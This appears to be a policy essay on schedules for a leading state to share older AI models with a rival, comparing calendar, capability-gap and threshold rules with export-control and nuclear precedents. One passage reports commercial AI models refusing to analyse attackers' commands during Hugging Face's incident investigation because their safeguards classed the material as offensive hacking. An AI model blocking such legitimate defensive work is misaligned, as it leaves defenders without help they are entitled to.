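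The simulations also suggest that a follower should act before the gap grows large. Sytsma tested a follower that responded only after the leader's income had reached five times its own. Strong measures to slow the leader's research and limit its hardware prevented the 100-fold gap in 93% of the cases without a self-reinforcing lead in technology, but in only about 12% of the cases with one. Acting earlier raised the 12% to about 25%. The chance of recovering from a fivefold gap therefore depended heavily on what had caused it.

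These results concern income, not military power. Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and leaves out alliances and accidents. The extreme outcomes also take years to develop, so the model is of little use for studying a crisis that lasts a week. The online summary gives a median of about 10 years when the lead in technology reinforces itself, with some cases as short as three, and 14.5 years otherwise.

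If deployment is what counts, the most important gap between the United States and China may be in chips, but its size depends on what is measured. According to figures from Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's Rubin R200 chip can do 25 times as many calculations per second as Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT when running a model. The Nvidia chip moves data to and from memory about five times as fast and has twice as much memory. Huawei could offset part of the difference by making more chips.

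### Two rivals a week apart

Suppose the leader's AI becomes able to break into the follower's networks reliably on 1 March, and the follower's AI reaches the same point on 8 March. The gap is trivial when measured as a ratio. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by about 4% in a week. Even at 24 points a year, the ECI would rise by about half a point in a week, which is less than the one-point difference that Epoch AI ignores when it compares countries.

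A general index could easily miss the change that matters. For example, an attack might work only if it disables 20 sites at the same moment, with an independent chance of success at each. If the AI's success rate at a single site rises from 90% to 99%, the chance that the whole attack works rises from 12% to 82%. That change multiplies the odds at each site by 11, far more than an ordinary week of progress would, so it would take a breakthrough or a very fast acceleration to happen in a week. But if the breakthrough were confined to hacking, an index that averages dozens of benchmarks would barely move.

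From 1 to 8 March, the leader could attack and the follower could not reply in kind. If the leader used that week to disable the data centres where the follower trains its AI, the follower might not reach the threshold on 8 March, and a one-week lead could become a lasting one. But the leader would need to be confident that its attack would work and that the follower had nothing equivalent in a private laboratory, and current tests could not establish either within a week. It would also have to accept the risk of retaliation by other means, including nuclear weapons.

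Defence depends much more on deployment than attack does. If the new ability is finding and repairing security flaws, a state gains little from it until engineers have repaired the systems in its power stations, hospitals and ministries. Suppose this takes the leader six months and the follower four. If the leader starts on 1 March and the follower a week later, the leader finishes on 1 September and the follower on 8 July. The follower is secure almost two months earlier, despite having the weaker model at the start. The deployment view therefore fits defence better, while the threshold view fits attack better because an attack needs much less preparation.

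With rivals this close, a sharing schedule measured in months would make no difference. But if the follower depended on the schedule, a 12-month lag would extend the dangerous period from a week to a year. In that time the leader could finish repairing its own networks and still have six months to attack without fear of retaliation in kind. The longest lag a follower could safely accept therefore depends partly on how quickly the leader can use a new ability.

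## Months, capability or both: the possible sharing rules compared

Any sharing agreement needs a rule for working out which model the leader owes the follower on a given day. There are five main options:

- Under a calendar rule, the leader shares every model $L$ months after finishing it, and $L$ never changes.
- Under a generation rule, the leader shares its previous major model each time it finishes a new one. The lag is the time between the two models, and the gap is the improvement from one to the next.
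- Under a fixed-gap rule, the leader shares a model once its newest one is better by an agreed amount $g$. The lag is whatever value of $L$ makes $c(t) - c(t-L)$ equal to $g$.
- Under a threshold rule, the leader shares a model once a named condition holds, for example that power companies and banks have repaired the flaws the model can find. The parties fix neither a lag nor a gap.
- Under a mixed rule, the parties combine these. The leader could share each model at a set date or a set gap, whichever comes first, subject to a minimum and a maximum lag. Or the parties could recompute the lag every quarter as $g/r$, using the pace $r$ of the previous quarter.

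The gap here is the difference in capability between the leader's newest model, released or not, and the best model it has shared. The follower's own models don't affect this gap, so the follower gains nothing by making them look weak.

Loose versions of these rules already exist for other recipients. A US executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before other trusted partners, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). Whether the order covers a model depends on a classified test of hacking ability, so the rule uses capability to select models and a number of days to limit the government's head start. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* also combines timing with a threshold, proposing that American laboratories publish open-weight models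 on a predictable schedule once the models have passed independent risk evaluations. In return, the laboratories could cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law.

Stafford and Trager's bargain, in which the leader shares one older discovery for each new one, is close to a generation rule. Some companies have moved towards a similar rule. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) says OpenAI approved its open-weight model GPT-OSS partly because it was less capable than the leading closed models, including OpenAI's own GPT-5, which came out two days later.

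### The rules on a steady and an accelerating path

On the steady path in the table below, time horizons double every four months. On the accelerating path, the one illustrated earlier, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

The calendar lag is 12 months and the permitted gap is three doublings, which are equivalent on the steady path. For the generation rule, the leader finishes a major model every six months, Moonshot's usual interval according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). For the threshold rule, defenders need nine months to prepare for each model, whatever the pace of progress. The rule that combines a date with a gap has a minimum lag of three months and a maximum of 12. Each cell gives the lag in months, then the gap in doublings.

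| Rule | Steady path, months 12, 24 and 36 | Accelerating path, month 12 | Accelerating path, month 24 | Accelerating path, month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 12 / 3 | 12 / 3.4 | 12 / 5.3 | 12 / 13.2 |
| Generation | 6 / 1.5 | 6 / 1.8 | 6 / 3.0 | 6 / 8.7 |
| Fixed gap | 12 / 3 | 10.4 / 3 | 5.9 / 3 | 1.5 / 3 |
| Threshold | 9 / 2.3 | 9 / 2.6 | 9 / 4.2 | 9 / 11.2 |
| Mixed, date or gap | 12 / 3 | 10.4 / 3 | 5.9 / 3 | 3 / 5.3 |
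| Mixed, recomputed quarterly | 12 / 3 | 9.3 / 2.7 | 5.5 / 2.8 | 1.7 / 3.4 |

While progress is steady, the choice of rule hardly matters, because the parties can set any of them to give the same lag and gap. On the accelerating path, the leader's time horizon is doubling every 12 days by month 36. It is then about 9,000 times the follower's under the calendar rule and 8 times under the fixed-gap rule. But to keep the gap that small, the leader has to share models that are only about six weeks old.

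The threshold rule looks like a calendar rule here only because defenders always take nine months to prepare. If they took longer, the lag would grow, and if they never finished, the leader would never have to share.

Recomputing the lag every quarter works well at first. On the first two dates, the gap is slightly below three doublings because progress was faster in the latest quarter than on average over the whole lag. But the lag stays the same between reviews, and in the quarter that begins in month 36, the gap grows from 3.4 doublings to 9.4.

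Under the generation rule, the lag depends heavily on what counts as a new model. If OpenAI had been the leader and had counted GPT-4, o1, o3 and GPT-5 as its generations, it would have shared GPT-4 after 21 months, then o1 and o3 after about four months each. The follower would have been 17 points behind on the ECI at the first handover, then 5, then 3. With a broader definition of a generation, the lag almost disappears. Brookie, deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues report in *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* that a commission of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, counted eighteen frontier models in eight months, or one every other week.

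Under a generation rule, the leader could also postpone a handover by calling its next model an update. Even an honest leader might slow down for reasons unrelated to the agreement. According to The Business Times, Moonshot expects its six-month interval to stretch to a year or more if it loses access to computing power abroad. If that happened to the leader, the follower's lag would double too.

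### The case for a date

The most important of the calendar rule's three advantages is that nobody has to measure ability. The parties don't have to choose a yardstick, which matters because the gap between models depends on the skill measured. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking and about seven months behind at reasoning about furniture assembly, compared with four months overall. A 12-month delay is the same length for every skill. The parties would still have to know when the leader finished each model, but it is much easier to establish a date from a developer's records than to establish a model's capability by testing it.

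A date is also hard to dispute once both sides have signed. They might argue beforehand about how long the delay should be, but they only have to settle it once. American officials and companies had a similar argument over the executive order. One draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before its launch, while some companies preferred a shorter period, such as 14 days (Gold and Holmes, 2026, *White House postpones executive order on AI*). Without a date, the parties can have the same argument over every model. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). A follower on those terms would never know when it would get access.

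Third, people can plan around a date. The leader's network engineers would know how long they had before the follower received a model that could find flaws in their systems. The follower would know when to have chips ready to run it. The Manhattan Institute finds that developers can't plan around American open-weight releases, because these are voluntary one-off events, and gives this as a main reason developers build on Chinese models instead.

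The main objection to a calendar rule is that it permits an unlimited gap when a gap is most dangerous. The leader could get 13 doublings ahead, or 30, without breaking the rule. The parties could renegotiate if progress sped up, but by then the leader would have the most to lose from a shorter lag and the follower would have the least to bargain with. A better reply to the objection is that such a large acceleration may never come. After a one-time speed-up, the gap would stop growing within a year, and the parties may prefer the risk of a large gap to relying on disputed tests. How well the calendar rule works therefore depends on the future pace of progress, and the follower bears most of the loss if progress accelerates more than the parties expected.

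### The case for a fixed gap

A fixed-gap rule directly limits the leader's advantage, which is what the follower fears. The parties don't have to forecast the pace of progress, because the lag adjusts by itself. The leader also gets some protection, because it keeps its lead if progress stalls.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the idea that the capability gap is the right thing to control. In its game-theoretic model, a laboratory decides when to release a new AI model, and then a defender and an attacker race to find the same software flaws. Giving both sides the new model at once doesn't help the defender and can hurt it, and withholding it from both doesn't help either. The defender does better only if it gets the new model while the attacker still has the old one, so the gap between them matters rather than the level they share. The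 ability figures come from a panel of language models rather than measurements, so the comparison between policies is more informative than any particular number.

Two rival states each attack and defend, so this result implies that the gap protecting the leader's networks also exposes the follower's. Under a fixed-gap rule, both sides would at least know how large that protection and exposure were.

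One remaining objection is that the leader would have to share its most dangerous models fastest. On the accelerating path, the lag shrinks from more than ten months to about six weeks while the models become far more powerful. AI Frontiers points out that people understand the risks of models behind the frontier increasingly well, while a frontier model may have unfamiliar ones. Six weeks leaves little time to learn about them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) emphasizes that a mistake would also be permanent, because nobody can recall weights once they are public. Nor can a government recall weights it has given to another, unless the recipient agrees to delete every copy and can prove that it has. Even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they train it further.

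Defenders of the rule can reply that the leader already has these dangerous models, and that every extra week of delay leaves the follower exposed to them. In August 2025, AI Frontiers opposed any enforced gap between closed and open models, partly because even the best models gave bad actors only a negligible advantage. That argument is weaker now, because by the following spring Anthropic's Mythos had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws for about 50 partner organisations, according to R&D World.

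The leader could also offer supervised access instead of weights. Özcan and colleagues suggest programmes for vetted users and closed environments where researchers can work with a model without seeing its weights. The leader could then withdraw a model that turned out to be dangerous, but the follower would depend on its rival for help in a crisis. Hugging Face had a similar problem in July 2026 while investigating a break-in by AI agents. Safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked analysis of the attackers' commands because they classed the material as offensive hacking, and the company had to finish the work with a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines.

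A fixed-gap rule also rewards the leader for hiding progress. If the leader conceals one doubling under a three-doubling rule, the real gap is four doublings, and on the steady path the real lag is 16 months instead of 12. A calendar rule has the same weakness if the clock starts at release. Concealment may also slow the follower's research. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow closely. American laboratories could hold back new models for an extra six months without slowing their own progress, and their Chinese rivals would have to wait that much longer to learn from them.

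The usual answer to this is to inspect unreleased models, as METR has already done at Anthropic with the company's permission. Inspection is a reasonable answer when a company wants it, but much less reassuring when a government doesn't want it.

A fixed capability gap also takes away the leader's reward for moving faster. Under a 12-month calendar rule, a leader that makes three doublings a year has sole use of each for 12 months, or 36 doubling-months of exclusivity for each year of work. If it makes six doublings a year, it gets 72. Under a fixed gap of three doublings, a leader that makes six a year has to share each one after six months, so it still gets only 36 despite having paid for twice the progress.

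People who worry about a race might count this as an advantage, because sharing is meant to shrink the prize for coming first. The leader could still earn money from customers, since handing a model to one rival government doesn't make it free for everyone. But the rule would weaken the leader's reasons to invest in research and to sign.

### Defences that take months

The most serious objection to a shrinking lag is that some of the work needed to make a model safe to share may always take months. The leader has to test the model, find out what it could do in hostile hands, and fix weaknesses in its own power grids, banks and hospitals before the follower gets it. If progress speeds up tenfold and the lag shrinks to match, the leader will share models before finishing this work.

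A model by Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, makes the problem precise. A developer gives a new model to chosen defenders at time zero and releases it to everyone at time $\tau$. The defenders need a random time $T_P$ to put protection in place. Adversaries need a random time $T_S$ to obtain an adequate substitute by theft, distillation, their own research or someone else's release. The head start is useful only if the defenders finish before both the adversaries and the release date:

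$$T_P < \min(T_S, \tau)$$

Commey assumes that the developer keeps to its announced date, that a substitute is either good enough or useless, and that the two random times are independent. Both follow exponential distributions, which means that the chance of finishing in the next week is always the same, however long the work has been going on. If defenders finish at a rate of $\mu$ per year and adversaries at a rate of $\lambda$, the average times are $1/\mu$ and $1/\lambda$ years, and the chance of success is

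$$P = \frac{\mu}{\mu + \lambda}\left(1 - e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right)$$

The fraction is the chance that the defenders would beat the adversaries if the model were never released. The term in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the release.

In Commey's worked example, defenders take two years on average ($\mu = 0.5$), adversaries take three months ($\lambda = 4$) and the window lasts one year. The fraction is then 1/9 and the bracket is 0.989, so the chance of success is about 11%. Even an endless window would raise the chance only to 1 in 9, because the adversaries usually find a substitute long before the defenders are ready.

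In a sharing agreement, the defenders are on the leader's side, the adversary is the follower and the window is the scheduled lag. The average time to a substitute then roughly corresponds to the unaided lag. The next table applies the formula to this example and to the baseline values Commey uses elsewhere, where defenders take just under five months on average and adversaries just over a year. None of these values is estimated from data.

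| Window | Slow defenders, fast adversaries | Commey's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2% | 9% |
| 30 days | 3% | 18% |
| 90 days | 7% | 42% |
| 6 months | 10% | 60% |
| 12 months | 11% | 70% |
| No end date | 11% | 72% |

With the baseline values, a fixed-gap rule that cut the lag from 12 months to six weeks would reduce the chance of success from 70% to about 25%. If the follower would soon catch up unaided, no window is much use, so a shorter lag does the leader little harm. The objection is therefore strongest when the follower would take a long time to catch up unaided, which is also when it gains most from sharing.

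Under the formula, the probability stays the same if defenders and adversaries both become twice as fast and the window halves. The objection that a shorter window does harm therefore holds only if defenders fail to keep up with the general acceleration.

There is good reason to think they would fail. In Landolt and colleagues' model, the defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and then wait for users to install it, while the attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit. Suppose that finding, writing and testing each have a one-in-four chance of success per round, shipping takes one round, and a tenth of users install the patch in each round after that. On average, the exploit is ready after 8 rounds and the last user is safe after 23, so some users are exposed for 15 rounds. A better AI model that doubles both sides' chances cuts this only to 13, because installation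 takes just as long as before. If only the defender has the better model, the figure falls to 9. (These numbers leave out the attacker's other route, which is to work backwards from the patch.)

Organisations also differ in how fast they can act. Mozilla used Mythos to fix 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, but it writes its own software and can send updates directly to users, which a hospital with old equipment can't do. Safa Shahwan Edwards, one of the experts in Brookie and colleagues' collection, objects that access to a frontier model is not the same as the capacity to use it.

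Commey's model simplifies the defenders' task by treating deployment as a single event, although a country's hospitals and power companies would finish at different times. It leaves out patches that don't work and leaks from the chosen defenders, both of which would make the head start less valuable. It also leaves out events that affect both sides, such as the release of an open-weight model that gives defenders and adversaries the same tool. The exponential distribution probably overstates the benefit of short windows, because it gives the defenders some chance of finishing on the first day. If testing and installation took at least three months, the true figure for a 30-day window would be zero rather than 18%.

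Commey lists six quantities that the model needs but nobody has measured. They include how long sophisticated adversaries need to get a substitute and how long defenders need to turn access into working protection. Parties basing a minimum lag on this formula would have to guess both.

### Waiting for a condition

Commey advises tying early access to milestones, such as tested patches and protected systems, because the length of a window doesn't show whether defenders have used it. In a sharing agreement, this would be a threshold rule under which the leader would hand over a model when its defences were ready, whether that took three months or two years.

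Research on software flaws shows why the parties might still want a date. When someone discovers a flaw, the software's maker usually gets some time to repair it before the discovery becomes public. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models how long that period should be. In the model, a planner acting in the public interest sets the length, knowing that it will affect how quickly the company works and how good its patch is. According to Landolt and colleagues, the best deadline is long enough for the company to write a patch and short enough to make it hurry. The usual period in the industry became 90 days, with a possible 30-day extension.

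A leader under a pure threshold rule would have no such deadline. It would also have much less reason to hurry than a software company, because working slowly on its defences would let it keep its best models to itself for longer. A maximum lag would remove that incentive, since the leader would have to share the model by the deadline whether or not it was ready. The follower may prefer a maximum lag, but it is risky for everyone if the leader really isn't ready.

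The comparison with software flaws has limits. A disclosure deadline usually concerns one flaw and one company, while a new AI model may expose thousands of flaws in products from many companies at once. Disclosure also has coordinating bodies that act for the public, such as the CERT Coordination Center in the United States, but rival states have no equivalent that both would trust.

The 90-day period may now be too long. Landolt and colleagues argue that it works only if attackers don't already know about the flaw, if the company can repair it before someone else finds it, and if attackers need a while to turn a published patch into an exploit. AI is making all three less likely. Turning a patch into an exploit used to take days or weeks and now takes hours. A sharing agreement has a similar problem, because a long lag protects the leader's networks only while the follower has no other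 way to get a comparable model.

A threshold rule also requires an agreed threshold. Özcan and colleagues, who propose tying a model's openness to its demonstrated safety, found no common standard for when a model is safe to release. One company could withhold a model as dangerous while another released a similar one. They also ask whether some future models might be too dangerous to release under any conditions. Under a threshold rule, the leader would never have to share such a model, so the follower would never get access to the systems it feared most.

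Governments may not want to publish their thresholds either. Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework American officials were using to decide on new models in October 2026 was still secret. Outsiders didn't know which models it covered or whether it ruled out sharing with foreign governments. A state can keep the rules for its domestic policy secret, but a follower can hardly rely on a sharing condition it isn't allowed to read.

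### Trust and measurement

Under a calendar rule, the follower needs to know when the leader finished each model and whether the file it receives is that model. The leader could help with the second by giving the follower a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights when training ends. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the model, but a year later the follower could use it to check the file it received. A match would prove that the file existed a year earlier, but not that it was the leader's best model at the time. The follower would still need inspectors to look for a better one.

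A generation rule requires the same checks and a definition of a new model that the leader can't get around by changing a name. The obvious definition, a minimum improvement in test scores, would require the tests that a generation rule was supposed to avoid.

The fixed-gap rule is the most demanding for the leader. Someone the follower trusts has to test the leader's newest secret model repeatedly, and the results reveal how fast the leader is progressing, which is some of the information it most wants to protect. Under a threshold rule, to prove that its power grid's defences weren't ready, the leader would have to show its rival where the grid was still vulnerable. A neutral inspector could confirm the leader's claim without passing on the details, if the two sides could agree on one.

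Mixed rules still require tests, but the parties can limit the damage from a false result. With a minimum lag of three months and a maximum of 12, a false result can change the lag by nine months at most. A rule that recomputes the lag every quarter has no such limit unless the parties add one. If the leader makes its progress look 20% slower than it is, the formula $g/r$ gives a lag 25% too long. The follower could compare the reported pace with public indexes such as the ECI, but those wouldn't reflect any speed-up in models the leader hadn't released.

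## Controls and treaties that chose between dates and performance

Governments have already had to choose between time-based and performance-based limits when deciding which supercomputers, AI chips and uranium centrifuges a rival could have. The closest parallels are four American export policies and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The Iran agreement was negotiated between rivals, but the United States set the export limits by itself and could change them without the consent of the countries it restricted.

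### Supercomputers and a limit that kept rising

In the 1990s, American companies needed a licence to sell fast computers to many countries, because the machines had military as well as scientific uses. The government measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. *Export Controls*, a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, describes how the government raised the speed up to which most computers could be sold without a licence from 1,500 to 2,000 MTOPS in January 1996. The government also sorted countries into four tiers by how much they worried American officials. Sales to tier 1, mainly Western Europe, needed no licence, while Russia, China and India were in tier 3.

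The limit then rose quickly. GAO gives the figure for August 2000, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) gives the last two:

| Date | Limit above which exports needed a licence |
|---|---|
| Before January 1996 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| From January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS |
| From August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| Before January 2002 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| From January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |

The first two figures applied to most exports and the others to countries such as Russia and China, so they are only roughly comparable. Treated as one series, they show the limit growing 95-fold in six years, doubling about every 11 months. Between August 2000 and January 2002 it doubled about every six months.

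Ordinary chips were improving, so a fixed MTOPS limit would have covered more and more everyday machines. Buyers could also build a powerful system out of weaker ones. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* counts clusters of easily available workstations or personal computers as high-performance computers. GAO recommended that officials consider judging each computer by the highest speed to which its owner could expand it, or requiring manufacturers to modify machines for tier 3 countries so that nobody could upgrade them past the limit. GAO recorded that the Commerce and Defense departments studied a few alternatives to the existing measure, but neither of these.

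Both the size of the limit and what it measured went out of date. MTOPS described a computer's theoretical speed, which is a poor guide to how well it does a particular job. By the time of GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), the government had replaced MTOPS with the weighted teraflop.

President Clinton decided in 1993 that the government should assess its computer controls periodically. One of the resulting studies, later released by the Commerce Department, was *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), which set three conditions for an effective control. Some important security problems must require powerful computers, some rival countries must be able to work on those problems, and the computers must have features that make them controllable. Better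 ordinary chips mostly undermined the third condition, so a computer could remain useful for weapons research long after officials could no longer keep it from anyone.

A 1998 law required the President to justify any higher limit in a report covering the military uses of computers at the new level and their effect on national security. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), the report for an increase planned in July 1999 did not fully meet the legal requirements. In 2002, GAO found that the administration had concentrated on how widely available the computers were, and it asked for a more thorough analysis. In 2006, it reached a conclusion similar to the one in 1999.

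Even the evidence on availability was open to dispute. An earlier Stanford University study by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart was a key element in the 1996 decision. When GAO checked the study's evidence, American manufacturers reported no sales lost to foreign competitors in tier 3 countries, and GAO's analysis suggested that those countries could not freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from non-American suppliers. The government may therefore have raised the limit before it had to, although the later pace of progress suggests it would have had to fairly soon.

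A sharing agreement for AI would lack two things that helped the supercomputer controls. First, a supercomputer is large, and American officials could arrange to check on it after delivery, whereas a recipient can copy a model's weights in secret. Second, American manufacturers made money from every increase in the limit, so they had a reason to press for increases. A leader that gives older models to a rival government for free has no industry with that incentive, so if the schedule became too strict, the pressure to relax it would have to come from the follower.

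### From a couple of generations to the largest possible lead

The United States previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain key technologies. At a technology summit on 16 September 2022 (Boston Global Forum, 2022), Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said it now had to keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips.

The old aim was measured in generations and worked roughly like a generation rule. When American companies brought out a new generation of chips, an older one could become exportable. The new aim has no unit and no upper limit. Progress can't make it out of date, but nobody can say when the United States has achieved it, because the lead could still be larger even after American chips improve, and it is too small whenever China's chips improve.

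Suppose the best American chips double in performance every two years. Under the old aim, the exportable level also doubles every two years, so the ratio between the best chip and the best exportable one stays the same. If officials instead freeze the exportable level, that ratio quadruples in four years, even though they haven't tightened the control.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still had to set numerical limits. It restricted exports of advanced chips from October 2022 and then expanded the controls "in fits and starts", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Sullivan's change came from a strategic judgement about what chips were for and did not require a new measurement of the gap.

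The new aim of the largest possible lead is a poor model for sharing, because a leader with that aim would not sign an agreement to share. But it shows how quickly a permitted gap can disappear when only the leader's policy supports it. A follower that had relied on staying two generations behind would have had no written agreement to appeal to.

### Model weights and the best open model

BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) is the only one of the five cases that dealt with AI models themselves. The Biden administration published it on 15 January 2025, in its last week in office. It required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, which it defined by training compute, with a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. Open-weight models were exempt, as Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains. If someone published an open-weight model above that threshold,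 closed models trained with less compute than that model would no longer need a licence.

To deal with copying, BIS also applied the control to fine-tuned versions of a model and to quantized versions, whose weights are compressed. The control extended to models trained abroad on chips subject to American controls. Companies from listed friendly countries could receive controlled weights without a licence, but only if they stored them in a facility that met security guidelines and was outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

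The link to open models made sense because there is little point in guarding a model when a rival can download an equivalent one. It also meant that a private company, even a Chinese one, could raise the American threshold by publishing a large enough model, without any decision by BIS.

Training compute was a weak choice of unit, though, because it doesn't account for better algorithms. At the rate of software progress that Sytsma uses, a developer in January 2027 would need only a sixteenth of the compute to match a model from January 2025. A model as good as one at the original threshold would then take about $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations and fall outside the control. The link to open models had the same weakness, because an efficient open model such as DeepSeek's R1, released in the same month as the rule, could match a closed model that used far more compute without raising the threshold.

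None of this had time to happen. Companies had 120 days to comply, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. In May 2025, as that period ended, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster mentions protests from industry and American allies, mostly about the rule's worldwide limits on chips. BIS formally rescinded most of the rule on 19 November 2026, including the category for model weights. In the rescission, BIS wrote that the rule "has never been enforced", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). BIS therefore dropped the threshold for weights along with an unpopular policy on chips, so the decision is little evidence of whether the threshold would have worked.

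The Diffusion rule's subject is closer to model sharing than that of any other case here, but its purpose is almost the opposite. Under the rule, a model's weights could be exported freely once an open model had been trained with at least as much compute. A sharing schedule that used the same test would usually give the follower something it could already download, much like a schedule whose lag is longer than the follower would take to catch up unaided.

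### Chips pegged to what China can make

In August 2025 John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, proposed that the United States sell China chips only slightly better than the best China can make itself at a commercially relevant scale. He set out this "rolling technical threshold" in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (House Select Committee on China, 2025). He objected to limits based on American technology, such as selling China the fourth-best American chip, because they rise whenever American chips improve.

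BIS would set the threshold using total processing performance, performance density, memory bandwidth and the speed of connections between chips. Each year, the intelligence agencies would assess what China could produce. Moolenaar also wanted to limit China's total AI computing power to 10% of America's, to prevent what he called "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips".

Moolenaar turned the proposal into a bill, the SCALE Act, in April 2026. *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) lists the bill's numbers, which differ from those in the letter. By then, the Trump administration had adopted its own rule for Nvidia's H200 chip. *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026) gives the terms of that rule.

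| Proposal or rule | How good the chips may be | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Moolenaar's letter, August 2025 | Slightly better than China's best mass-produced chip | Until China has 10% of US computing power |
| H200 rule, January 2026 | The H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips, case by case | Up to half as many as go to US customers |
| SCALE Act, April 2026 | Up to 110% of the performance of chips China makes at scale | Until rivals control hardware equal to 5% of the US total, after which officials would normally refuse |

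A 10% advantage is small. If Chinese chips double in performance every two years, China would reach the permitted level by itself in a little over three months. However, the bill does not limit the gap between the two countries. If American chips improved faster than Chinese ones, the gap would widen every year even if the rule worked as intended. Moolenaar says he wants an "ever-widening gap" in total computing power. The rolling threshold is therefore very different from a fixed-gap rule, even though both set moving performance limits.

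The permitted level would also be hard to measure. Under the bill, China makes a chip "at scale" if production covers at least 25% of its annual demand. The Commerce Department projected that Huawei could make up to 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025, which would meet the threshold if Chinese demand were 700,000 comparable chips but not if it were a million. In *Moolenaar* (2025), a December statement, the congressman argued that Huawei's flagship chip probably came from Taiwan and South Korea. If he was right, China's own best chip was worse than it looked and the permitted level should have been lower. China would also have a reason to exaggerate what its factories could do, unlike a leader under a fixed-gap rule, which has a reason to hide its progress.

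The *SCALE Act*, a bill in the US Congress, would require the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence to set a "rolling annual standard". It was still in committee in August 2026 (PolicySoup, *SCALE Act*, 2026) and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027.

In December 2025, after meeting Xi Jinping, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for months. BIS then replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review and required independent testing of the chips in the United States. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, defended the change, saying that controls "should evolve with changes in technology". But The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that, according to three people,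 he had pressed his staff to speed up approvals. This suggests that pressure had at least some influence on the individual decisions as well as on the policy.

Naming a chip also let the permitted gap change with time. When Trump approved the H200, Nvidia was selling one newer generation, Blackwell. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that by November 2026 the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's leading Rubin chips. The rule had not changed, but the gap had grown to roughly the couple of generations that Sullivan rejected in 2022.

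China itself had largely refused to accept deliveries of the H200, a researcher at Georgetown University told TechCrunch, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, three times the number of Ascend chips that the Commerce Department had expected Huawei to make in 2025. Moolenaar wanted China to stay dependent on American processors, but Beijing wanted its companies to use Chinese ones. On 17 November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips to China and gave no reason. A follower could likewise refuse shared AI models if it thought relying on them would weaken its own developers.

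That same week, the US government restricted foreign data centres that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies, a route that Moolenaar's letter had called a loophole. The new limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Like the old MTOPS limits, it is fixed, so data centres will reach it with fewer chips as chips improve. BIS (2026) officially describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), questions whether BIS has the legal authority for all of it, because the agency had backed a bill granting such powers, which Congress has not passed.

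The comparison with AI models fails for limits on quantity. Customs officers can count chips, and a limit of half as many as American customers receive has a clear meaning. A similar limit on copies of a model would be useless, because the recipient can make more.

### Iran: a year's warning, for a limited time

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement wanted Iran to be at least a year away from "breakout", the point at which it would have enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. This was a gap stated in time, but it depended on physical quantities. In simplified form,

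$$\text{breakout time} = \frac{W}{n\,e}$$

where $W$ is the enrichment work still needed, $n$ is the number of centrifuges and $e$ is the work each one does in a month. Suppose that a country is 12 months from breakout and replaces its centrifuges with the same number of machines that are four times as productive. It is then only three months away. A limit on the number of centrifuges would have gone out of date as soon as Iran had better ones.

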